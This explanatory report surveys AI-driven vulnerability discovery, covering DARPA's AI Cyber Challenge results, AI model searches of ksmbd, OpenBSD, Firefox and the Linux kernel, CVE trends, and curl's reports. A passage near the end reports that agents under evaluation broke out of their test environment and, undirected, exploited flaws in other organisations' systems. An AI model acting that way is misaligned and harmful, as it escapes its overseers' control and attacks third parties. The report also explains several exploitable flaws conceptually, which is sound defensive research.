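Each team built a system that had to find flaws, prove they were real and repair them without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, whose scored round in summer 2025 lasted about 143 hours. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, states that internet access was limited to approved language models and the resources needed to build the systems.

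Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the finalists' code and the organisers' records for *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the fullest account of the final. Several of them were on the winning team, but organisers and members of other teams also worked on the study.

The scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects in C and Java, including the network analyser Wireshark and PDFBox, a library for PDF files. In 16 challenges, a system had to search a whole project. In the other 32, it had to look for flaws in a particular code change. The changes with planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while Wireshark has 4.9 million lines. These changes contained 30 of the 63 planted flaws, so the organisers had already greatly narrowed the search for nearly half of them.

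A system could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| A proof, meaning an input that makes the program fail | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A judgement on whether a static analysis report is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Submissions other than bundles lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. The organisers also multiplied the points for each challenge by a factor that depended on accuracy. Team Atlanta gives this factor as 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. A system with 90 per cent of its submissions correct lost almost none of its points, while one with 40 per cent correct lost 13 per cent.

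### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. They didn't reuse the original vulnerabilities, because a language model might have memorised them from its training data.

But planted flaws are new, so they haven't been through the years of review and fuzzing that the natural flaws left in heavily audited code have survived. Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the final's challenges for up to six hours per harness on 16 processor cores, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. OSS-Fuzz would probably have caught natural flaws that easy to find long before then.

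The planted flaws were also easier to find in other ways. The organisers did not score projects without harnesses, so every flaw that counted was in code a fuzzer could reach, unlike many of the natural flaws that OSS-Fuzz missed. A proof had to make the program fail visibly, which excluded logic bugs like the misdelivered note. A few planted flaws were backdoors that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag", as hacking contests do. The competition's detection rate therefore probably overstates the share of remaining flaws that the same systems would find in old, well-tested code.

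### The semifinal and a real bug in SQLite

In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA tested nearly 40 systems on five projects: the Linux kernel, SQLite, the web server Nginx, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika (DARPA, 2024). The systems found 22 of the 59 planted flaws (37 per cent) and patched 15 (25 per cent). The total of 59 comes from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award-ceremony slides of Carney, DARPA's programme manager.

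Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, also found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted. Its system, Atlantis, combines language models with traditional program analysis, and the team had not known that SQLite would be in the competition. The flaw was in SQLite's text search extension, in a function that reads a list of options. Each option should have a name followed by a value, so the function takes two items at a time. Simplified, it works like this:

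```c
for (i = 0; i < count; i += 2) {
    name  = option[i];
    value = option[i + 1];        /* assumes there is a value  */
    ...
    if (value[0] == '0')          /* crashes if there is none  */
        ...
}
```

If the user gave a name without a value, the last round of the loop read one item too many. SQLite had filled that memory with zeros, so the function followed a pointer to address zero and crashed. The flaw was again a missing check, in this case that the number of items was even. Two similar functions in the same file had this check, so a reader comparing all three could have noticed the omission.

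AIxCC Reporting (2024) reported the bug to SQLite's developers for the organisers in *Crash in FTS5 Module*, and the developers fixed it the same day. Their first fix also added checks to two functions that already had them, according to Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*. Atlantis had produced its own working patch in about 15 minutes. The team concedes that human researchers might call the bug trivial. Finding it earned no points because the semifinal scored only planted flaws.

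### The results of the final

The systems improved a great deal between the semifinal and the final a year later. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average, down from two hours in the semifinal.

Published accounts give two different success rates for the same results. At the award ceremony, Carney presented totals of 54 flaws found (77 per cent) and 43 patched (61 per cent) out of 70 planted. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raises the rates to 86 and 68 per cent. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* includes the same correction, and Zhang and colleagues also count 63, with 40 in C and 23 in Java. The 68 per cent is a share of all planted flaws, although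 DARPA's announcement describes it as a share of those "identified". The systems patched 80 per cent of the 54 flaws they found.

The 86 per cent is also the combined result of seven systems. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their system, which came fourth, found 28 flaws. Six were zero-days and the other 22 were planted, which is 35 per cent of all the planted flaws.

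The rise from 37 to 86 per cent is not a reliable measure of progress either, because the challenges had changed. In the final, the organisers often pointed the systems to a particular code change, and they used the standard OSS-Fuzz set-up, which saved the teams a lot of engineering.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per completed task and compared this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Carney's slides count every successful proof, patch, judgement or bundle as a separate task. The seven systems spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each comes to about 2,360 completed tasks. The total would have been only 1,414 if every system had proved, patched and bundled all 63 planted flaws once and judged all 13 static analysis reports. The 2,360 tasks therefore probably include repeated proofs of the same flaw. One finalist, Lacrosse, submitted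 more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

Cost per flaw is a fairer comparison with a bounty. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that took second place, spent $39,600 and found 28 vulnerabilities, about $1,400 each. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, but it excludes the cost of developing the system.

Some patches that pass automatic checks are wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, proofs of the planted flaws and asked it for patches. Of 53 patches that passed every automatic test, experts rejected 20. Some only suppressed the crash, while others changed what the program did. One, for example, made an image library produce wrong colours at the edges. In the final, 84 per cent of the patches Team Atlanta submitted were correct.

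### The three winning designs

All three winners used both language models and fuzzers, but gave them different roles.

The winner, Team Atlanta, put reliability first. Its entry, Atlantis, was several independent systems that shared as little as possible, so that if one failed, the others would keep running. For C programs, one system relied on a heavily modified fuzzer and used language models mainly to write starting inputs. Another kept the fuzzer simple and used models much more, including agents that explored the code on their own and wrote inputs to trigger a suspected flaw. A third specialised in Java and searched for ways to reach calls that an attacker could exploit, such as those that run commands.

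Trail of Bits built its system, Buttercup, around standard fuzzers. Buttercup's language models wrote short programs that generated test inputs, which the fuzzers then mutated. The company split the work into small, well-defined steps and avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-range ones would be enough.

Theori, a US and South Korean security company, used AI models for almost everything and kept fuzzing as a backup. Its system, RoboDuck, began with a conventional static analysis tool and several models that read the code in pieces. This step produced many false alarms, and around 99.9 per cent of the tool's warnings were false.

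Theori (2025) filtered the reports in two stages. A model first judged whether each report was likely to be real, for about $0.001 per report. An agent then read the code behind the most promising fifth, for about $0.50 per report. Filtering 10,000 reports this way would cost roughly $1,010, compared with $5,000 if the agent read them all. For each report that passed both stages, another agent tried to write an input that would crash the program, using a debugger to see what went wrong. RoboDuck also sent these attempts to its fuzzers, which sometimes caused the crash before the agent did.

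| Team | Score | Correct submissions | Spent on models | Spent on computing | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | $29,400 | $73,900 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | $21,100 | $18,500 | $181 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | $11,500 | $20,300 | $151 |

Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of penalties for inaccurate submissions. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews before the results, reports that Theori allowed itself to submit up to two patches without an input that triggered the flaw for every patch with one. Three of the patches without such an input were correct, but Theori lost 16.3 points for its many incorrect submissions. Without accuracy penalties, it would have finished about seven points ahead of Trail of Bits.

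### Why the scores say little about searching

Reliability explains most of the gap between first place and the rest. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but scored little after the third and fourth of the seven phases. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause was Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's system stopped permanently when its main computer ran out of memory. Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) reports that RoboDuck had come first in the semifinal, a much smaller test.

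Team Atlanta nearly failed too. Hours before the deadline, it discovered that Atlantis would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. The team had added this rule so that the system would not modify harnesses, but in a final test the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project. After the fix, the system still silently failed on every challenge from one Java project.

The finalist 42-b3yond-6ug, led from Northwestern University, had the second-highest score for finding flaws but finished sixth overall because a software error cost it most of its points for patches. Its proofs earned 70.1 points, compared with 79.6 for Team Atlanta and 54.3 for Theori. It relied mainly on traditional fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on language models. Its result doesn't show that fuzzing beat language models, though, because many of the flaws that a fuzzer could find came in the later phases,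 when two of the team's strongest rivals were scoring little.

### What fuzzers and language models each found

The fuzzing experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a better comparison because they ran the fuzzer in a laboratory where nothing else could break. The table compares its results with those of all seven competitors. The third row was calculated by subtraction.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
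| The ordinary fuzzer found the flaw | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the competitors found it | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The fuzzer did well in C, where most of the flaws were memory-safety errors, but badly in Java, where inputs often need more structure and many flaws made a program hang or run out of memory.

Zhang and colleagues credit language models with finding most of the 22 extra flaws. Trail of Bits, Theori and the fourth-placed team mostly ran ordinary fuzzers alongside their models, yet each found several flaws that the fuzzer had missed. This evidence is indirect, since nobody reran the systems without the models. Some teams also had private collections of starting inputs, which may have helped.

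Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that gave the systems a specific code change to examine. A model could read the change, work out what it broke and write an input to trigger the flaw. Two teams had fuzzers designed to steer toward a chosen part of the code, but in these challenges those fuzzers found no flaws that the other teams missed.

In other cases, the program decoded its input before using it. To reach one flaw in PDFBox, an input had to contain valid compressed data, and a random change to compressed data usually produces something the program can't decompress. The models wrote Python scripts that built an input and encoded it correctly, instead of writing the data directly. Compression is the same kind of barrier as a checksum, and such a script can get around it by changing the contents before compressing them.

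### What the systems missed

The competitors missed nine planted flaws altogether. If DARPA's count and the fuzzing results are both right, an ordinary fuzzer could find two of the nine.

The two C flaws that neither found were in the download tool curl. To reach them, a model had to work through several data transformations, including AES encryption, and its errors built up with each step. In Java, much of the difficulty came from one PDFBox harness with six planted flaws, four of which made the program hang. Hangs produce nearly identical reports, so the systems tended to treat different flaws as one. An easily triggered hang also kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach the other flaws.

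Some systems also triggered a flaw and then discarded the evidence. A flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, crashed the program only when the same input ran twice. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems ran theirs once and discarded it when the program didn't crash. In another project, five flaws differed only by line number, and several systems filtered them out as duplicates. Detecting one flaw in a video decoder required a sanitizer for arithmetic errors instead of AddressSanitizer. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.

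The static analysis reports raised a similar problem, since only eight of the 13 described real flaws. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits confirmed a report only if they had an input that crashed the program in the right place. Otherwise they gave no answer, because failing to trigger a flaw does not show that it isn't there. Systems that let a language model decide could also reject reports, and the best of them judged 10 of the 13 correctly.

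Later systems have found flaws that every finalist missed. Sheng and colleagues tested FuzzingBrain V2, the successor to the fourth-placed system, on the final's 40 C flaws, and it found 36. Team Atlanta had found 29 during the competition, and Claude Code found 26 in the same test as FuzzingBrain V2. FuzzingBrain V2 must have found both curl flaws, since neither is among the four it missed. Its developers had competed in the final and knew the challenges, but the result suggests that encrypted input was not a lasting obstacle. FuzzingBrain V2 still missed the systemd flaw that needs two runs.

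### Natural flaws and the follow-up hunt

The final also turned up natural flaws, and eight of its challenges contained no planted ones. In August 2025, DARPA announced 18 natural flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, and said project maintainers had found and fixed one of them at the same time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. Most of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space. Of the ten C flaws, four were arithmetic overflows and at least two were memory-safety errors that read or wrote outside an array, one of them in Wireshark.

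Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes a practice round in which RoboDuck found many ways to crash SQLite besides the bugs planted for the contest. Most had little bearing on security, but at least two were relevant to it, including a write past the end of a block of memory in an extension that handles zip files. SQLite's developers have fixed both.

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams up to $200,000 each to search software that matters to critical infrastructure. When the search ended in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid $830,000 of the $1.4 million available.

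Before the hunt, the teams had to modify their systems to find natural flaws, handle a wider range of inputs than the competition's fixed format, and write reports that maintainers could read instead of sending results to a scoring program. The 83 finds are better evidence than the final's score that these systems can find flaws that earlier searches missed, but they don't show what share of flaws the systems detect.

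## What have AI agents found in old code since 2025?

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, a server in the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. When OpenAI released a new model called o3, he decided to test it on the flaws he had already found by hand. He published the results in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*.

### A hundred readings of the same code

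The known flaw that Heelan chose was a use-after-free, a memory-safety error in which a program frees memory and later uses it. For each session, ksmbd keeps a record of the logged-in user. If a client with a valid session logs in again through Kerberos, a common authentication system, ksmbd deletes the old record and relies on the login code to create a new one. However, the login can end without a new record, and other parts of ksmbd can still reach the deleted one. A reader has to trace the code through several functions to see this, but Heelan thought he could explain the flaw fully to a colleague in ten minutes.

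Heelan gave o3 the login handler, the functions it calls and the code that receives requests, about 3,300 lines in total. He told the model to look for use-after-free errors, described how ksmbd works, and urged it to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. o3 had no tools and could not run the program, so it was not an agent in this test. Heelan ran the same prompt 100 times.

The model found the flaw in 8 runs, wrongly reported no flaw in 66, and produced 28 false alarms (the published figures add up to 102). Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model from Anthropic, found it in 3 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

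A search that finds a flaw in 8 per cent of runs can still be useful if it is cheap to repeat. At that rate, 36 runs give a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw at least once. They would also produce about ten false alarms, and a person would have to check every report because o3 could not run the code to test its findings.

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of the server's commands, about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But another report described a use-after-free that Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs a user off.

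The new flaw, CVE-2025-37899, arises because a client can attach two connections to one session. When the client logs off over the first connection, ksmbd waits for that connection's requests to finish and then deletes the user record. It does not wait for the second connection, which may be in the middle of a request that needs the record. The failure depends on the exact timing of the logoff and the other request, as with the kernel bugs that syzbot often cannot reproduce.

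The report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's proposed fix for the first flaw, which was to clear the pointer to the user record right after deleting the record. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because the protocol let another connection use the record between the two steps. Heelan had relied on this feature of the protocol to trigger an earlier flaw but overlooked it when writing his fix. He went back to o3's reports on the first flaw and found the same mistake in some of them and, in others, a note that clearing the pointer was not enough.

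Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. He concluded that o3 could make expert researchers much more productive but would not replace them soon. His test needed an expert to choose the code, name the type of flaw and sort the reports. Less than a year later, Anthropic's agents were doing most of this work.

### How Anthropic's agents searched

In early 2026, Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview by putting each program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. They then started a coding agent with a short instruction that amounted to asking for a vulnerability in the program, without telling it what type of flaw to look for.

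The researchers gave each agent a different file to focus on, starting with the files the model had ranked highest on its scale of 1 to 5. Without this division of labour, hundreds of agents might have found the same flaw.

To test a guess, an agent could run the program, add code to show what was happening inside it, or pause it in a debugger. At the end, the agent reported either no flaw or a flaw with a demonstration and the steps to reproduce it.

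A second agent, also running Mythos Preview, then judged whether the reported flaw was real and interesting. This filtered out flaws that were valid but would affect almost nobody. Human reviewers checked the most severe of the remaining reports before Anthropic sent them to developers.

The researchers had used the same simple set-up with earlier models, and they say they did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this work. Its better results probably come from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from a better search procedure. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening to find a serious vulnerability, and by morning it had found one and written a program that exploited it.

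### The OpenBSD flaw of 1998

Many of the flaws the agents found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was in code that OpenBSD's developers added in 1998 to track which stretches of data a receiver has confirmed. An attacker anywhere on the network could use the flaw to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections.

In the earlier example, the only hole in the list was bytes 11 to 14, and OpenBSD crashed if a new confirmation started both at or before byte 11 and after byte 20. No number on an ordinary number line meets both conditions, but TCP's numbers wrap around to zero, so they form a circle.

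A smaller circle of 100 numbers, from 0 to 99 and then back to 0, shows how this allows the seemingly impossible case. To decide which of two numbers comes first, the code subtracts one from the other. It treats a number as later if it is up to 49 steps ahead, and as earlier if it is further ahead. This gives the right answer for numbers that are close together. For example, 3 is five steps ahead of 98, so it counts as later even though it is smaller.

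Now suppose a confirmation starts at 65. The code treats 65 as later than 20, because it is 45 steps ahead, but as earlier than 11, because it is 54 steps ahead. Both conditions are true, so OpenBSD deletes the only hole in the list and then tries to attach a new one to it.

In the real circle, the start has to be about two billion away from the numbers the connection uses. A single check on the start would have prevented this, but leaving it out is usually harmless, and the comparison is correct for every number an honest receiver sends. To find the flaw, the agent had to notice that an attacker could use the missing check to break the comparison, and that the broken comparison let the code reach a branch that otherwise never runs.

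### What the search cost

Carlini and colleagues ran their agents on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The flaw described above was the most critical they found. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The same runs produced several dozen other findings. Dividing the cost equally among them gives a few hundred dollars per finding, though most were presumably less important. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. Besides the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's video decoder, they found several others, and the developers had fixed three of those by the time Anthropic published its results in April.

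These figures cover the model's use but not the work of checking its reports. Checking is quick when the code crashes under a sanitizer, because such a crash is hard to dispute, but it can take an expert much longer when nothing crashes.

### Mythos Preview against earlier models

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points to these projects. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can cause, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, in which the attacker takes complete control of what the program does next.

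Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused 150 to 175 basic crashes and about 100 at tier 2, but only one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the first two tiers and a handful in tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

The difference is largest for the most serious crashes, which suggests that Mythos Preview was better at both finding weaknesses and following them up. The results are striking because OSS-Fuzz had already been fuzzing these projects, although some may have had poor harnesses, as GStreamer did. Even Mythos Preview caused a crash at fewer than one in ten entry points, so a single run without a crash is weak evidence that the code is sound, especially since a model may succeed on a later attempt.

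One of the flaws was in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language rather than C or C++. Cloud companies use these monitors to run several customers' systems on one computer and keep them apart. The language normally prevents memory-safety errors, but it lets programmers bypass this protection where they have to, for example in code that deals directly with hardware. The flaw was in code that bypassed the protection, and it let a customer's system write into the monitor's memory. The model could not turn this into a working attack.

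### How many of the findings are real

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, but developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of all its potential findings. Anthropic could not describe the rest without helping attackers. For some, it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document about the flaw. Changing a single character in the document would change the hash, so when Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it existed in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

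A hash shows only that Anthropic had written something down, so outsiders had to wait for better evidence that the findings were correct. Anthropic's first figures came from 198 reports that its contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases, and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. The claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities depended on the model's ratings being about as reliable for the reports that nobody had yet reviewed.

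Lbath and colleagues report that by May, in a larger check, independent firms had assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6 per cent of them. The rate may not apply to all its findings, because Anthropic had said it would send the most severe ones to human reviewers first.

Lbath and colleagues used this result in a wider comparison of AI systems. They rated each system on how much work it left to people and how often its results were correct. Mythos Preview could find and confirm flaws in a given program without human help and was right about as often as an expert, even in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. No publicly available system had matched this on real software by early November 2026.

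Public systems had reached similar accuracy on other software. A security firm confirmed 96 per cent of the findings from Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. In another test, 94.5 per cent of the reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a downloadable model, were correct. These rates are higher than Mythos Preview's, but they don't show that the public systems are better at finding flaws. An agent can score well by reporting only obvious flaws, and less scrutinised code has more of them. The study measured accuracy this way because people can check the flaws a system reports but don't know how many it missed.

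The study gave its highest rating for independence to agents that chose their own targets. In the main example, which was an accident, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had directed them to. Hugging Face and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, each confirmed the incident.

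Fixes are another sign that a report was correct, but they lag far behind the findings. By early November 2026, developers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 flaws that Anthropic reported after a review by an outside firm, or 25 per cent. They had fixed 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly, or 5 per cent. A report that hasn't led to a fix can still be correct. Developers fixed only 26 per cent of syzbot's reports within 90 days, even though syzbot finds bugs by making the kernel fail. A volunteer project that suddenly receives hundreds of reports may not have time to deal with them.

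### Firefox and the Linux kernel

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, and Carlini and colleagues write that all of them were real. They credit Address Sanitizer, which makes it easy to distinguish real memory-safety errors from the model's mistakes.

Anthropic also used some of these flaws to test how well its models could write exploits. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for flaws it found in Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. At least some of the flaws were therefore serious enough for an attacker to use, although Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had already fixed them.

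Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to search Firefox itself, and published an account of that work in May 2026. Lbath and colleagues list Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft as vendors that have shipped many times more fixes after searching their own code. OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). The earlier searches probably missed some of these, because it would be surprising if all of them were in code that Mozilla had added since the spring.

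The largest single set of flaws came from the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a $1.2 million run in which the company's agents validated 948 vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them. All were local privilege escalations, which let someone with an ordinary account on a computer gain full control of it. Such flaws matter most on shared machines and to attackers who have already broken into an account.

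In OpenAI's system, scout and analyst agents search for flaws, and later stages check that each flaw is real, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. The system identified 1,724 flaws and used 948 of them to gain administrator access. Gaining that access is a stricter test than causing a crash, because it shows directly that the flaw is a vulnerability. The other 776 may be harmless, or the agents may have failed to find a way to exploit them. Human researchers reviewed the findings before OpenAI reported them.

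*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. These were natural flaws in the Linux kernel, one of the world's most closely watched programs, and each came with proof that it was exploitable. Trail of Bits had spent about $1,400 per flaw in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, where many of the flaws were planted and easy to find.

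Many of the 948 flaws had probably been in the kernel for years, since Linux vulnerabilities lasted nearly five years on average in the study of lifetimes by Alexopoulos and colleagues. But developers change the kernel constantly, so we can't tell from the total alone how many of the flaws were old.

However, Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. If that means a third of the 948, nobody was openly discussing the other 630 or so.

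Overlap on this scale would once have been surprising. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 per cent of privately held zero-days each year. The two figures measure different things, since public discussion of a flaw is not the same as independent discovery. But Linux's developers have changed their rules to ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public, presumably because they expect others with similar models to find it too.

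### What the public records show

Reports from AI companies cover the companies' own successes. The catalogue of CVEs covers every finder, including those who used no AI, so it offers a broader check on whether discovery has really changed. Lbath and colleagues compared the records for 2026 with those for 2025:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
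| Share rated high or critical | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (January to October) |

The catalogue gained 2.3 times as many records in 2026 as in 2025, and monthly additions rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records increased for every class of vulnerability and from about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue them. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft together accounted for two thirds of the increase.

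Between July and October 2026, the monthly number of severe flaws at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times that of 2025. Most of this increase followed the general rise in records, so searchers were mainly finding more flaws of every age. But old flaws also increased somewhat more than the general rise would explain, as their share of the records with a known age grew by 6 to 9 percentage points.

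Researchers can estimate a flaw's age only if they know which release introduced it. They know this for most Linux kernel records but for only 2 to 3 per cent of other records. Results based on these estimates are therefore good evidence about the kernel but much weaker evidence about software in general.

### How much of the increase is due to AI

Records that name an AI system as the finder made up between 2.4 and 2.8 per cent of the total in each quarter of 2026. These records rose by about 2,000 and the total by about 50,000, so they directly account for only about 4 per cent of the increase.

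AI's real share is probably larger. Only 43 per cent of the 2026 records name any finder, and a person who used an agent can take the credit without mentioning it. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat the count as a lower limit. The records give no upper limit, so AI may have caused most of the increase or only a modest part of it.

Some indirect evidence points to AI. The number of records that companies and projects issued for their own software rose to 2.8 times its earlier level, after growing by a factor of no more than 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025. The number from outside organisations, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose to only 1.6 times its earlier level. The owners had always had access to their code, so the sudden increase suggests that they had gained a better way to search it. They may also have started to publish more of the flaws they fixed, which would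 raise the count even if they found no more than before.

In 2026, 70 per cent of the credits for finding vulnerabilities went to people or groups whom no earlier record had credited. This share had fallen every year since 2022, to 51 per cent in 2025. One would expect this rise if AI had let people without much experience find vulnerabilities, like the Anthropic engineers who left Mythos Preview running overnight.

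It is unclear whether AI explains the rise in severity. The share of flaws rated high or critical rose even when Lbath and colleagues compared only the same issuers or the same types of flaw, so a change in who was reporting does not explain it. But flaws whose records name an AI system were about as severe as other flaws from the same issuers. Many of those other flaws may also have been found by AI without the record naming it, or severity may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers recommend that organisations record which tool found each flaw, which would help to settle this.

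Some security practitioners expect the surge to end once agents have searched the existing code and developers have fixed what they found. At the end of October 2026, the monthly number of records was still rising, and there was no sign that the old flaws were running out.

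## What happened when one tool after another searched curl?

Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, has the clearest public record of what a new tool finds in code that other tools have already searched. The CVE catalogue can't show this, but curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes what searchers found, including false reports and searches that found nothing. Curl's maintainers, not the companies involved, decide which reports describe a vulnerability and how severe it is.

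In May 2026, curl had about 176,000 lines of C, which is small for such an important program. Stenberg estimates that its library, libcurl, has 30 billion installations, including in phone apps, cars and dishwashers.

### How well protected curl already was

According to Stenberg's *curl security audit* (2016), the project was already running thousands of tests non-stop on several platforms and tolerated no warnings from its static analysis tools. One of these tools scanned the code every day and had not found a problem in a long time. Stenberg still felt that the developers might be missing something, so he asked for an outside audit, which Mozilla paid for. Five experts from the security company Cure53 spent 20 days on the code and reported 23 issues, the news site Security Affairs writes. They rated four of these as high-severity flaws.

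By 2026, curl had many more defences. Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), list human review, audits, sanitizers, round-the-clock fuzzing, a ban on certain C functions and checks on code complexity, among others. Until early 2026, curl also had a bug bounty. According to AISLE, a security company that uses AI to search code, the bounty produced 81 discoveries and paid more than $90,000 in rewards over seven years.

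### False reports and useful ones

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four vulnerability reports a week, and only a small fraction were valid, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Assessing a report could take several of the security team's seven members hours or days.

Language models had made false reports much easier to write. Stenberg's slides describe one that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugger session showing a crash that never happened. The report was polite and confident, so a maintainer had to check the details to find out that none of them were real.

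That autumn, AI tools also began to produce useful findings. The security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl's maintainers results from AI-based code analysers, and these results helped them fix real bugs. According to AISLE (2026), its search produced 29 valid findings, five of which became CVEs. In one week of December, curl received six reports, of which two were clearly junk and one described a real vulnerability. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, adds that AI tools had found all three flaws then awaiting publication. If the maintainers had saved time by rejecting every report that involved AI, they would have rejected reports of real flaws too.

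The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Good reports kept coming, and Stenberg says the made-up ones had practically disappeared by spring. The project fixed four vulnerabilities in its March release and eight in its April release.

### One vulnerability from Mythos, then a record release

Anthropic offered important open-source projects access to Mythos, and Stenberg accepted. After a delay, somebody else with access ran the scan for him and sent him the report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also contained about 20 bugs that it did not class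 as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

Mythos scanned curl after AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier bugs were gone. The model read curl's files and checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source, whereas in Anthropic's own searches, agents ran OpenBSD's code about a thousand times.

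The Mythos report said the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, and called this consistent with curl's long history of fuzzing and audits. Seven weeks later, on 24 June, curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for one release. They included at least two use-after-free errors, a type of memory-safety error, that the scan had missed and other searchers then found. These errors had been in the code since 2023 and 2025.

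Stenberg's announcement about Mythos had prompted many searches for flaws in curl. By AISLE's count, its own system found six of the 18 flaws, another AI company's found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. AISLE was promoting its product, but several searchers clearly contributed to the release.

The oldest of the 18 had been in curl since March 2001, as SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports. Setting up an encrypted connection takes time, so libcurl keeps connections open and reuses them. On some connections, the client proves its identity with a certificate. Before reusing one of these, libcurl has to check that the application still wants to use the same certificate and private key. This check was incomplete, so an application that switched identities could end up on a connection it had opened under the old identity,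 and the server would keep treating it as the earlier user.

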